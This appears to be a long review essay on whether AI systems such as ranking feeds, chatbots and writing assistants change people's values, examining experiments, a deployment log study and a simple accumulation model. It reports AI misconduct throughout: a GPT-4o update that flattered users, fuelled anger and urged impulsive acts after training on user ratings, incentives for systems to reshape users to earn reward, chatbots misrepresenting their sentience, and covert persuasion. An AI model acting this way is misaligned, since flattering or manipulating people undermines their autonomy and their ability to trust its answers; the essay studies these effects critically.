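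Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the Meta AI chatbot using the heart emoji that users attach to about one in a thousand of its messages. They trained one model to predict which replies would get hearts, then trained the chatbot partly to produce replies that the model scored highly. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7% when this goal had a small weight and by 28% when it had a larger one. The chatbot's tone also became more positive and bubbly. When it was optimised too heavily for hearts, it began ending messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

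This experiment shows that training adapted a chatbot to its users, but it did not measure whether the users changed. An influence incentive would exist if some replies made people more inclined to give hearts later and training also rewarded the chatbot for those later hearts.

OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its GPT-4o update of 25 April had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened its main training signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company launched it because it did well in A/B tests. This is a commercial version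 of Krueger and colleagues' outer loop, with people choosing between models according to how users react.

*Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, argues that such sycophancy is predictable. If ratings reward affirmation, a model learns to treat comforting someone and agreeing with them as the same thing. In reported cases of delusional spirals, users said they were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them, and the assistant kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting an ordinary explanation.

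### How far ahead do deployed systems look?

The evidence is mixed on how far recommender systems optimise for long-term engagement. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues described this as a growing trend and cited work at YouTube and Meta that had significantly improved performance. Carroll was more cautious in a later comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. He wrote that most recommender systems were still myopic and looked for the item a user was most likely to engage with right then, though the developers of many were trying to use longer horizons.

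In published work on chatbots, Han and colleagues trained on an immediate reaction but used longer-term behaviour to help choose it. They chose hearts partly because hearts were associated with users coming back. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that she was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. They did not train on retention itself, and they warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model.

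Companies may want to extend the horizon further. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the April update's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This is a sensible response to flattery, which people may enjoy now and regret later. But a system with a longer horizon can benefit both from avoiding replies that users will regret and from changing users so that they no longer regret them.

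A study of chat logs suggests that a chatbot rewarded for long conversations might learn to encourage romance or misrepresent its own sentience. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined heavy users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to prompt such messages. A developer that ran A/B tests on conversation length would favour romantic chatbots only if romance caused people to keep talking.

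### Would people become more predictable?

Nora Ammann, a writer on AI alignment, draws a stronger conclusion from the work on performative power. She argues that companies profit from behaviour they can predict, so systems that can influence people will tend to make people's values simpler, more uniform or more polarised. For example, an AI assistant that predicts what a user wants for dinner could become more accurate by narrowing the user's tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries. This could happen without anyone intending it, and the user might feel that the assistant understood them better and better.

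Carroll replied that the incentive is to get more reward, and that this does not necessarily make people more predictable. Clickbait may get a click now but make the user's later behaviour harder to predict. The incentive might even favour users whose values keep changing, as long as those values stay in a range where almost anything the system does earns a high reward.

Simple arithmetic supports his argument. If a user clicks on one video in ten, a system that always predicts "no click" is right 90% of the time. If her interests change so that she clicks on half of them, the system's best guess is right only 50% of the time, but she clicks five times as often, which benefits a company paid by the click.

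Ammann's claim holds when the score is predictive accuracy, as in the feed that did best by predicting 83%. When the score is clicks or viewing time, predictability helps only if it increases them. It may often do so, because a feed that can predict exactly what someone likes wastes fewer recommendations. In Carroll's simulation, engagement was highest where users chose least randomly, which is partly why the planner pushed them there. But he and his colleagues deliberately built in that link between engagement and predictable choices, so the result can't show how common it is.

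They also disagreed about evidence that feeds make people's viewing more alike by favouring popular items. Carroll called this an accidental side effect, comparable to the way television changed how people consumed information. Ammann agreed that current recommender systems are mostly myopic and that the pressure towards predictability comes partly from the economic setting in which companies use them. But she said whether an effect is accidental depends on what one counts as the optimiser. A company that keeps whichever algorithm makes the most money may supply an incentive that the algorithm lacks, and so may an economy that runs increasingly on AI. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues support her, since their outer loop supplied such an incentive on a small scale.

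Carroll also objected that talking about the power of firms makes the problem sound like one of greed. Even a developer that wanted only the best for its users would have to specify which changes in their values were acceptable, and if it got this wrong, a long-horizon system could learn to produce the wrong changes. This seems right, so removing the profit motive would not be enough. Competition and regulation could still reduce the problem by limiting how much any one company can change people.

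### When people adopt the metric themselves

People can also come to value what a platform measures even if no algorithm adapts to them. Nguyen describes a relative who had planned a long European holiday with two old friends and was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. The friends wore Fitbits, which counted their steps and showed them the total. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not yet reached their daily goal. Nguyen suspects they never consciously decided that steps mattered more.

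Social platforms display numbers such as likes, followers and streaks of daily use. Someone may start posting photographs because she enjoys noticing the light in her street, and a year later think of a good photograph as one that gets a lot of likes. A ranking algorithm could speed this up by showing her the most popular pictures, but the same change could happen on a site that lists everything by date.

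In separate work on what he calls value collapse, Nguyen explains why such a change can be hard to notice. What people value guides what they pay attention to, so when an explicit metric defines exactly what counts, they stop looking beyond it. Students who care mainly about their grade average, for example, may pay less attention to curiosity or wisdom, which grades capture poorly. People normally find out that their idea of a good education is too narrow by coming across something valuable that it leaves out. If a metric has narrowed their attention, they will have fewer of these experiences, and the metric will seem adequate.

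Metrics can still be useful. Grades let people compare students of very different subjects, and measures of carbon dioxide emissions help countries coordinate. Nguyen objects to relying on such measures in areas like art or friendship, where the benefits of coordination are much smaller because nobody needs to compare one person's love of opera with another's.

AI could strengthen the effect by applying metrics more consistently than people do. A manager reading job applications may find an unusual candidate and realise that she has been looking for the wrong qualities. Software that ranks candidates by her original criteria would probably put that person near the bottom, and she would never read the application. She would then lose a chance to improve her idea of a good employee.

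The two problems also have different remedies. Showing posts in date order instead of ranking them would remove the algorithm's incentive to change its users, but people would still see the like counts, which they may have adopted as their own standard. Hiding those counts would address the problem Nguyen describes but wouldn't change the ranking algorithm.

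## Do recommendation feeds change values?

Experiments can show how easily feeds change real people, which simulations can't. Researchers have altered the feeds of tens of thousands of social media users and then surveyed them, mostly about politics. Some of the alterations had no measurable effect on users' attitudes, and others had a small effect. None of the experiments described here measured changes in people's values.

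### Switching the algorithm off

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta researchers ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one that gave some users a chronological feed for three months, showing them the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uvcivil language. But their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the two parties did not change significantly.

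Another of these experiments tested the idea that feeds polarise people by surrounding them with those who agree with them. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. They kept the algorithm on but made it show the treated users less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Over three months, like-minded sources supplied 36% of what the treated users saw, compared with 54% in the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction.

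The treatment was milder than it sounds. Most of the replacement content came from politically neutral sources, and political content made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. Participants also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

### Switching it on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Among these users, those who switched to the algorithm ended up with more conservative views on policy and current events than those who did not, by 0.12 standard deviations overall. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely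 to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Their party allegiance and affective polarisation did not change.

Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect on people who had already been using it. Their overall views were, if anything, slightly more conservative than those of people who kept it on, by 0.017 standard deviations.

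Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow partly explain the result. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservatives and political activists, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. In a smaller group who shared the contents of their feeds, people who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not. So if someone tries the algorithm and then turns it off, the accounts she followed while using it still affect what she sees. This could also explain why the Meta experiments found no effect.

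These results call for caution, partly because people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently from those who don't. The results held up after adjustment for age, education and similar traits, but the adjustment could not include personality. The algorithmic feed is X's default, so many of these people had probably used it before, which makes this an imperfect test of first exposure. The effects also seem to come from Republicans and independents, and the study covered only one platform at one time.

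### Changing what the algorithm promotes

Researchers can also keep a ranked feed and change what it favours. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans. A language model picked out political posts that combined several warning signs, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. For seven days, the extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

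Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. While people were scrolling, anger also fell by about five points out of 100 in the first group and rose by about five in the second, but there was no significant effect on emotions in the survey afterwards. Almost three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

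In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer experiment with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. For six months around the 2024 election, participants saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added stories from credible news outlets. On average, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves an average person past about 1% of the others. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Trust in other people rose slightly, but the alternative feeds had no significant effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, knowledge of the news or well-being.

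The alternative feeds only slightly changed how much time participants spent on the platforms. Participants spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but about 20 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly in the groups whose feeds added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. A feed can therefore improve an outcome researchers care about while its users like it less.

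### Political attitudes are not values

Views of Zelensky and feelings about Democrats or Republicans are attitudes, and time spent on a platform is behaviour. The policy priorities that Gauthier and colleagues measured come closest to values, but someone who ranks crime higher after seven weeks on X may have seen more posts about crime and concluded that it is rising, which is a change in belief. If they had come to value security more, the neighbouring and opposing values on Schwartz's circle should have shifted too, but Gauthier and colleagues did not test this.

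The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables* groups the planned outcomes of Stray and colleagues' experiment under conflict, information and well-being. No known field experiment has altered people's feeds and then measured the effect on their values, though one may exist.

The political results have debatable implications for values. Values are usually more stable than opinions about current events, so a feed that barely moves opinions in a few months would probably move values even less. The X experiment fits this pattern, since it changed opinions about the news but not party allegiance. But adults hear about politics from many sources and often have settled loyalties. A feed might have more influence over how much someone cares about looks, status or adventure, which none of these experiments measured. The participants were also adults, and those in Gauthier and colleagues'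 study were about 50 on average, an age at which values are usually more settled.

### Can short trials settle the question?

Sceptics can point out that these large experiments on real feeds had small or undetectable effects, even though some greatly changed what people saw. The Niskanen Center, a US think tank, took this view of the Meta experiments in introducing a podcast interview with Andy Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* It said that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization".

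The effects also show little sign of building up over time. One week of Piccardi and colleagues' treatment changed feelings towards the other party by more than two degrees, while six months of Stray and colleagues' treatments narrowed the gap between the parties by only 1.5 degrees. The comparison is rough because the two experiments changed feeds in different ways and used different measures. But if influence accumulated steadily, six months would probably have a much larger effect than one week. Stray and colleagues think that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, and that their results show the effect after this adjustment.

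One reply is that removing an influence is a poor way to measure what it has already done. Suppose researchers paid lifelong churchgoers to stay home for three months and found that their beliefs had not changed. That would not show that church had never influenced them. The X experiment gives this reply some support, because switching the algorithm on changed people's views but switching it off did not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook became less polarised. Leaving the platform removes the accounts a person follows as well as the ranking.

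Another reply is that experiments on individual users can miss effects on a whole society. Suppose that ranking by engagement leads politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, which makes every user ten points more hostile on a 100-point scale, and that seeing the ranked feed adds another point. An experiment that turns off the ranking for a thousand people will find only the one-point effect, because the treatment and control groups are both still exposed to the angrier posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, make this objection to the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't measure such effects. They expect their alternative feeds would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly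 because the experiment could not change feeds on phones. This is plausible but untested, and a change for everyone could also provoke a backlash that a small trial would miss.

These experiments could also have missed small effects. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more over three months. That limit is higher than the estimate given earlier for how much adults change in ten years of ordinary life, so Facebook could have had that much effect in three months without the experiment detecting it. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations every three months would add up to 0.12 in a year if each one lasted and the next added to it. The two sides disagree about whether shifts add up in this way.

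Both replies could excuse almost any null result, so they are useful only if they lead to different predictions:

| | If feeds have little influence | If short trials miss most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer exposure | Effects level off or fade | Effects keep growing, especially among young or new users |
| Return to the old feed | People soon return to their earlier views | Much of the change remains |
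| Switching a whole school or town | About the same effect per person as switching individuals | A larger effect per person |

The evidence so far is split. The X experiment suggests that switching the algorithm off does not undo its effects, but the modest result after six months counts against the effects growing steadily. None of these experiments changed the feeds of a whole community. They give good reason to doubt that a new ranking can transform adults' politics within months, but they are poor evidence of how feeds affect someone who grows up with one and whose friends all have one too.

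### Ranking by what people say they want

Feeds could rank posts by what people say they want to see instead of by engagement. To test how far the two differ, Milli and colleagues showed 806 Twitter users the top ten posts from the platform's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed, in mixed order. Overall, users wanted to see the algorithm's choices slightly more than the recent posts, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they wanted the algorithm's choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's choices were angrier and more hostile to political opponents, and reading them made users feel worse about the other side.

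The gap between what people click on and what they endorse therefore seems real in politics, but it doesn't extend to everything they see. Closing the gap would not necessarily make feeds less divisive. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the posts each person most wanted, the posts were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because the feed left out posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A modified version, which favoured less hostile posts whenever a user rated several equally, greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. Each feed drew on only about 20 posts per person, so a platform with millions to choose from might get different results.

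Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, went further and ranked people's own X feeds by Schwartz's 19 values. A language model scored how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6, and each user had a weight for every value, from −1 to 1. The post's rank depended on the sum of each score multiplied by its weight:

*score* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*₁₉*v*₁₉

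For example, suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5. A post that scores 6 for caring, 2 for achievement and 0 for everything else gets 5 points. A boast about a promotion that scores 6 for achievement and 0 for everything else gets −3 and falls towards the bottom of the feed.

In the first of two experiments, 141 people compared X's ranking with a ranking based on one of their own most important values, as measured by a questionnaire. They picked out the value-based feed 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, 250 people chose the weights given to different values. They recognised the resulting feed 73% of the time if they had changed one weight and about 62% of the time if they had changed more. The method therefore makes a noticeable difference to the feed, though people find it harder to recognise a mixture of values.

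The order of posts in the value-based feeds had almost no relation to X's order, with an average correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. That is fair, but shuffling the posts at random would give a similar correlation, which suggests that X's ranking is largely unrelated to those values, not opposed to them.

X's own feeds contained more posts expressing personal values, above all pleasure and excitement, than posts about other people's welfare or social order. We would expect this if ranking by engagement favoured self-interest, but it may partly reflect what people choose to post. When users set the weights, posts about the welfare of others and of nature gained the most. Their settings correlated only moderately with their questionnaire answers (0.39 on average), so what people want in a feed only partly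 matches what they value in life.

These experiments used values to rank feeds but did not measure whether the ranking changed participants' values, and each participant used the system for only one session. Like a personal assistant, such a feed could over time anchor people to their current values, including values that an earlier feed helped to form. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can push any one value up or down, so that nobody can completely filter out values that compete with their own.

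## Do conversations with AI change values?

Unlike the feed experiments, two experiments published in 2026 measured people's moral judgements or values before and after they talked to a chatbot. In one, five-minute conversations changed people's verdicts on moral cases, and the verdicts were still different two weeks later. In the other, a conversation changed how people ranked their values, but the change had disappeared by the next task. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the chatbots had different roles and the researchers measured different things. The first experiment's design leaves unclear how much of the two-week change came from the chatbot.

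### Pushing people's moral verdicts

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Each participant rated eight short scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor work. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the event and secretly tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about an unrelated topic, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

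The participant's first rating determined which way the chatbot pushed. If it was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for example by raising the pressure the person was under or asking whether the harm could be undone. If it was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness by stressing foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role. At exactly 5, it chose at random. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated the same scenarios again. Of these, 26 had experienced pushes in both directions, and their average ratings were:

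| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Push towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Unrelated chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Across all 47 people, pushes towards leniency lowered the average from 7.48 to 6.98, and two weeks later it was 6.81. Teng and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which people's conformity to others' opinions faded within about three days. They suggest that a chatbot's influence may last longer because chatbots can tailor their arguments more precisely.

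Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. They base this on the finding that participants rated the two kinds of chat as equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people may know that a chatbot is arguing with them and like it just as much. The researchers do not report asking participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds.

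### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

Because the direction of the chatbot's push depended on the first rating, some of the movement could be regression to the mean. A rating reflects both someone's usual view and chance, such as her mood or how she pictured the scene. Suppose a student would usually give the manager a 7 but gives him an 8 this time. When she rates him again, she will probably give him a 7, even if no one has argued with her. High first ratings therefore tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, the same directions in which the chatbot pushed them.

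The steady average after unrelated chats doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because high first ratings could fall and low ones rise without changing the average. In their supplement, Teng and colleagues therefore split these control scenarios into those with first ratings above 5 and those below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the five minutes of a chat, while the ratings that the chatbot targeted did, so regression to the mean doesn't explain the immediate effect.

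The two-week result is less secure. Between the second and third ratings, the high control ratings fell too, although nobody had argued for leniency. If there were no real tendency to fall, a change that large would occur only about once in 200 experiments. Teng and colleagues accept that this was regression to the mean. They point out that the targeted ratings did not fall significantly further over the same two weeks, and take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the targeted ratings had already fallen, and the control ratings may simply have had a similar drop later.

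A better test, which Teng and colleagues don't report, would compare the total change from the first rating to the third in targeted scenarios and in control scenarios with similar first ratings. Their averages suggest that regression to the mean could explain a sizeable part of the shift towards leniency. Across all 47 people, control ratings fell by about 0.2 points during the two weeks even though the low ones rose slightly, so the high ones probably fell by more than 0.2. The targeted ratings fell by 0.67 in total. The shift towards strictness was 1.48 points, which is harder to explain this way, but the supplement's two-week test for it covered only about 20 people and was not significant.

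Even the immediate result is hard to attribute to persuasion, because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale unless the first rating was exactly 5. Discussing an event for five minutes might make people's verdicts more moderate whichever side the chatbot takes, and the control chats don't rule this out because nobody discussed the event in them. If Teng and colleagues had chosen the direction at random for every scenario, the chatbot would have pushed about half of the high ratings even higher, and they could have separated persuasion from moderation.

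### Helping people think without advising them

The chatbots in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues had a more neutral role. The participants, 200 American adults, wrote advice on three real dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit. One was the job offer in another city, and another involved an 18-year-old who wanted to be a personal trainer but whose stepfather wanted him to study law. After writing each piece of advice, participants completed a different third of Schwartz's values questionnaire.

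Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The chatbots' instructions were to help the user reason without recommending anything, and they named no values.

Compared with the readers, people who talked to ChatGPT moved 0.43 points towards personal focus on a six-point scale. The shift was 0.38 points for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. Most of it came from self-enhancement values, which include power and achievement. Participants' unadjusted ratings of concern for others hardly fell, but success became more important to them by comparison.

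Nobody discussed the third dilemma with an AI, and after it the three chatbot groups' scores differed from the readers' by between −0.06 and +0.08 points. About two-thirds of the gap closed because the chatbot groups' scores fell, and the rest because the readers had also gradually moved towards personal focus, perhaps from thinking about the dilemmas. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small remaining effect, such as a tenth of a standard deviation.

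The chatbot groups also spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the readers, so extra time to think may explain part of the shift. People's ratings of their chatbot did not predict how far their values moved, which suggests that a company could not detect such shifts by asking users what they thought of the conversation.

All three companies' models moved people in a similar direction. Rahman and colleagues connect this with evidence that commercial chatbots tend to express the priorities of Western, educated and rich populations, which give more weight to autonomy and achievement. The experiment did not test that explanation. But if different companies' models do share a slant, their effects would not cancel out across society, even with several popular chatbots in use. Although participants moved in a similar direction, neither their value rankings nor their advice became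 detectably more alike.

### Why the two results might differ

Only one of the two chatbots was meant to change people's minds, which may explain why only its effect seemed to last. Research on deliberate attempts to change values gives this some support. Rahman and colleagues cite a half-hour exercise, from before the era of chatbots, that encouraged people to care more about others. Researchers could still detect its effect four weeks later, so value priorities can stay changed for weeks in at least some cases.

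The choice of measure probably matters as much. Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight events each time, so a participant could have remembered an argument about the manager, or just her last answer, without giving fairness any more or less weight in general. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questionnaire items each time, so participants had no earlier answer to repeat. If Teng and colleagues had asked about new events after two weeks, they might have found a much smaller effect.

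The samples also differed. The result for strictness comes from 26 people, while Rahman and colleagues had 50 in each group. Small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. The Hong Kong participants were also young, and young people's values are generally less settled.

### How long do changed opinions last?

Much larger experiments have tested whether conversations with AI change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade people in conversations averaging nine minutes. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect on opinions remained.

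The ratings in Hong Kong held steady or moved further over two weeks, which looks unusual compared with that decline. This is another reason to suspect that regression to the mean contributed.

Conversations with AI can also have lasting effects on factual beliefs. Teng and colleagues cite research by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which talking with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

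Most of these participants discussed an assigned topic as part of a study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compares this kind of conversation with covert persuasion over a longer period. A single open conversation about universal basic income shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that this would change the vote on the proposal by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion would change it by about one point, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. This counts against Altman's worry that a popular model might subtly convince everyone of something, at least for one political issue over two months.

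People who change their opinions do not necessarily change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compares 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, and finds no correlation between their effects on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. In a second study, giving information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to sign a petition. A changed answer on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that someone will act differently, and this may also be true of questionnaires about values.

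### Writing with a biased assistant

AI may also influence people's opinions while they use it for something else, such as writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side, and their answers in a later survey moved towards that side.

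*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended this work with 2,582 people and more contentious subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that opinions shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale in the first of the study's two experiments. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested text. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Most users did not notice the bias, and warning them about it before or after they wrote made no difference.

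These results show that people can be influenced without noticing, although eight weeks of covert persuasion failed. The two findings may be compatible, because the people who used the writing assistant wrote about the issue the survey covered and answered the survey soon afterwards. Williams-Ceci and colleagues did not test whether the shift lasted for weeks.

One possible explanation for the effect is that people work out what they think partly from what they write. The same could happen with values if, for example, an assistant kept steering someone's writing towards success. Rahman and colleagues found that participants' advice reused words and ideas from their own chatbot's messages. But how much they reused did not explain how far their values shifted, so this experiment doesn't support the explanation.

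### Asking Claude who is right

Experiments put people in conversations that they might never have had otherwise. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they used Claude models to classify the conversations so that researchers did not have to read them. One of their categories is "value judgment distortion potential". It covers cases where people leave moral judgements to the assistant, so that its values could override their own. Anthropic published these rates in its summary of the research:

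| Level | What the user does | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion on values, but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 conversations |
| Moderate | Regularly relies on the assistant to judge right and wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically hands moral judgement over to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 |

If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use to illustrate the scale, about 48,000 would be severe. The true rate could be quite different. More than 95% of the AI's classifications were within one level of a human's, but the rate for severe conversations is only a tenth of the rate for moderate ones, one level below.

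Unlike the participants in Hong Kong, users in many of the moderate and severe cases asked for a verdict on a partner, a relative or their own behaviour, with questions such as "am I wrong". Claude sometimes told them that their partner was toxic or that they should leave, and they rarely objected.

The rates measure how often a distortion could have occurred, and most of these users may have kept their own values. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018%, and distorted value judgements in none. They warn that finding none is not evidence of absence, because their method can detect a distortion only if the user recognises it in the same conversation. A user whose values have changed may not regret the change, so the method could miss it.

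Anthropic's summary does mention signs of distorted value judgements or actions in a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Users gave conversations with these signs a thumbs-up less often than average. They gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained a chatbot on such ratings could encourage it to give more moral verdicts. In the same set, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons that are unclear.

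### Were these changes in values?

Of these studies, only the one by Rahman and colleagues measured value priorities directly, and the shift they found was no longer detectable by the end of a single session. Teng and colleagues measured verdicts on particular events, although their paper's title refers to "lasting changes in human moral values". Someone who decides that the manager was under pressure, or that his decision could easily be reversed, may judge him less harshly while valuing fairness as much as ever. The chatbot was instructed to raise considerations of this kind.

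Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, which partly tests whether their values changed. If they had valued fairness less, they would probably have wanted a lighter punishment for the manager. But arguments for leniency did not significantly change punishment ratings, either immediately or after two weeks. Arguments for strictness did raise them after two weeks, from 3.23 to 4.25. Teng and colleagues argue that the chatbot targeted judgements of immorality, which are separate from judgements about punishment. That is a reasonable explanation for the weak effect, but it also suggests that the chatbot changed how participants rated immorality more than it changed the values behind those ratings.

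The political experiments mostly seem to show changes in beliefs. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to emphasise facts and evidence, opinions shifted by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when they told the models only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the models to use moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of the listener's existing values, worked less well than that basic instruction. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. People may therefore have applied their existing values to new information, some of it false. The experiments did not set out to change values, so they do not show that values resist persuasion.

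The evidence therefore suggests that conversations with AI can have lasting effects on some opinions and beliefs, and a brief effect on value priorities. It does not yet show lasting changes in values.

A brief shift could still have lasting consequences if someone makes a big decision during it. Mira might accept the job in another city just after a conversation that made her career seem more important. Her priorities could return to normal that evening, but she would still have the job. Since people's values tend to adapt to their circumstances, a few years in the new job might change hers more than the chatbot did.

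## Can small shifts add up to lasting capture?

Mira's conversation with the chatbot might change her priorities for only an hour. But many people talk to a chatbot every day and open a feed several times a day, so the effect of one session is a poor guide to how they will change over a year. That depends mostly on how much of each shift remains when the next one comes.

### A model of repeated exposure

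Suppose each exposure adds a shift *s*, in standard deviations, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated total survives until the next exposure. The total is *s* after one exposure, *s* + *rs* after two and *s* + *rs* + *r*²*s* after three. As long as *r* is below 1, it levels off at:

*total* = *s* / (1 − *r*)

If each exposure causes a shift of 0.05, a quarter of what counts as a small effect, and 10% of the total survives between exposures, the total levels off at about 0.06. If 95% survives, the total levels off at 1.0, which is a large change. Doubling the size of each shift would only double the total, so persistence matters more than the size of one effect.

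Even a large total shift can fade, so it need not amount to capture. If someone kept 95% of the change between exposures and then stopped using the system, they would lose about half of it in the time that 14 exposures used to take. For the change to last, *r* would have to be extremely close to 1, or something outside the model would have to sustain the change, such as a job or friends the person chose while their values were different.

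If shifts always faded as quickly as the one Rahman and colleagues measured, a year of daily conversations would shift people about as much as a single conversation. Political persuasion lasts longer. In the large British study, roughly 40% of the effect survived for a month. At that rate, the effect of monthly conversations on the same issue would level off at about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation.

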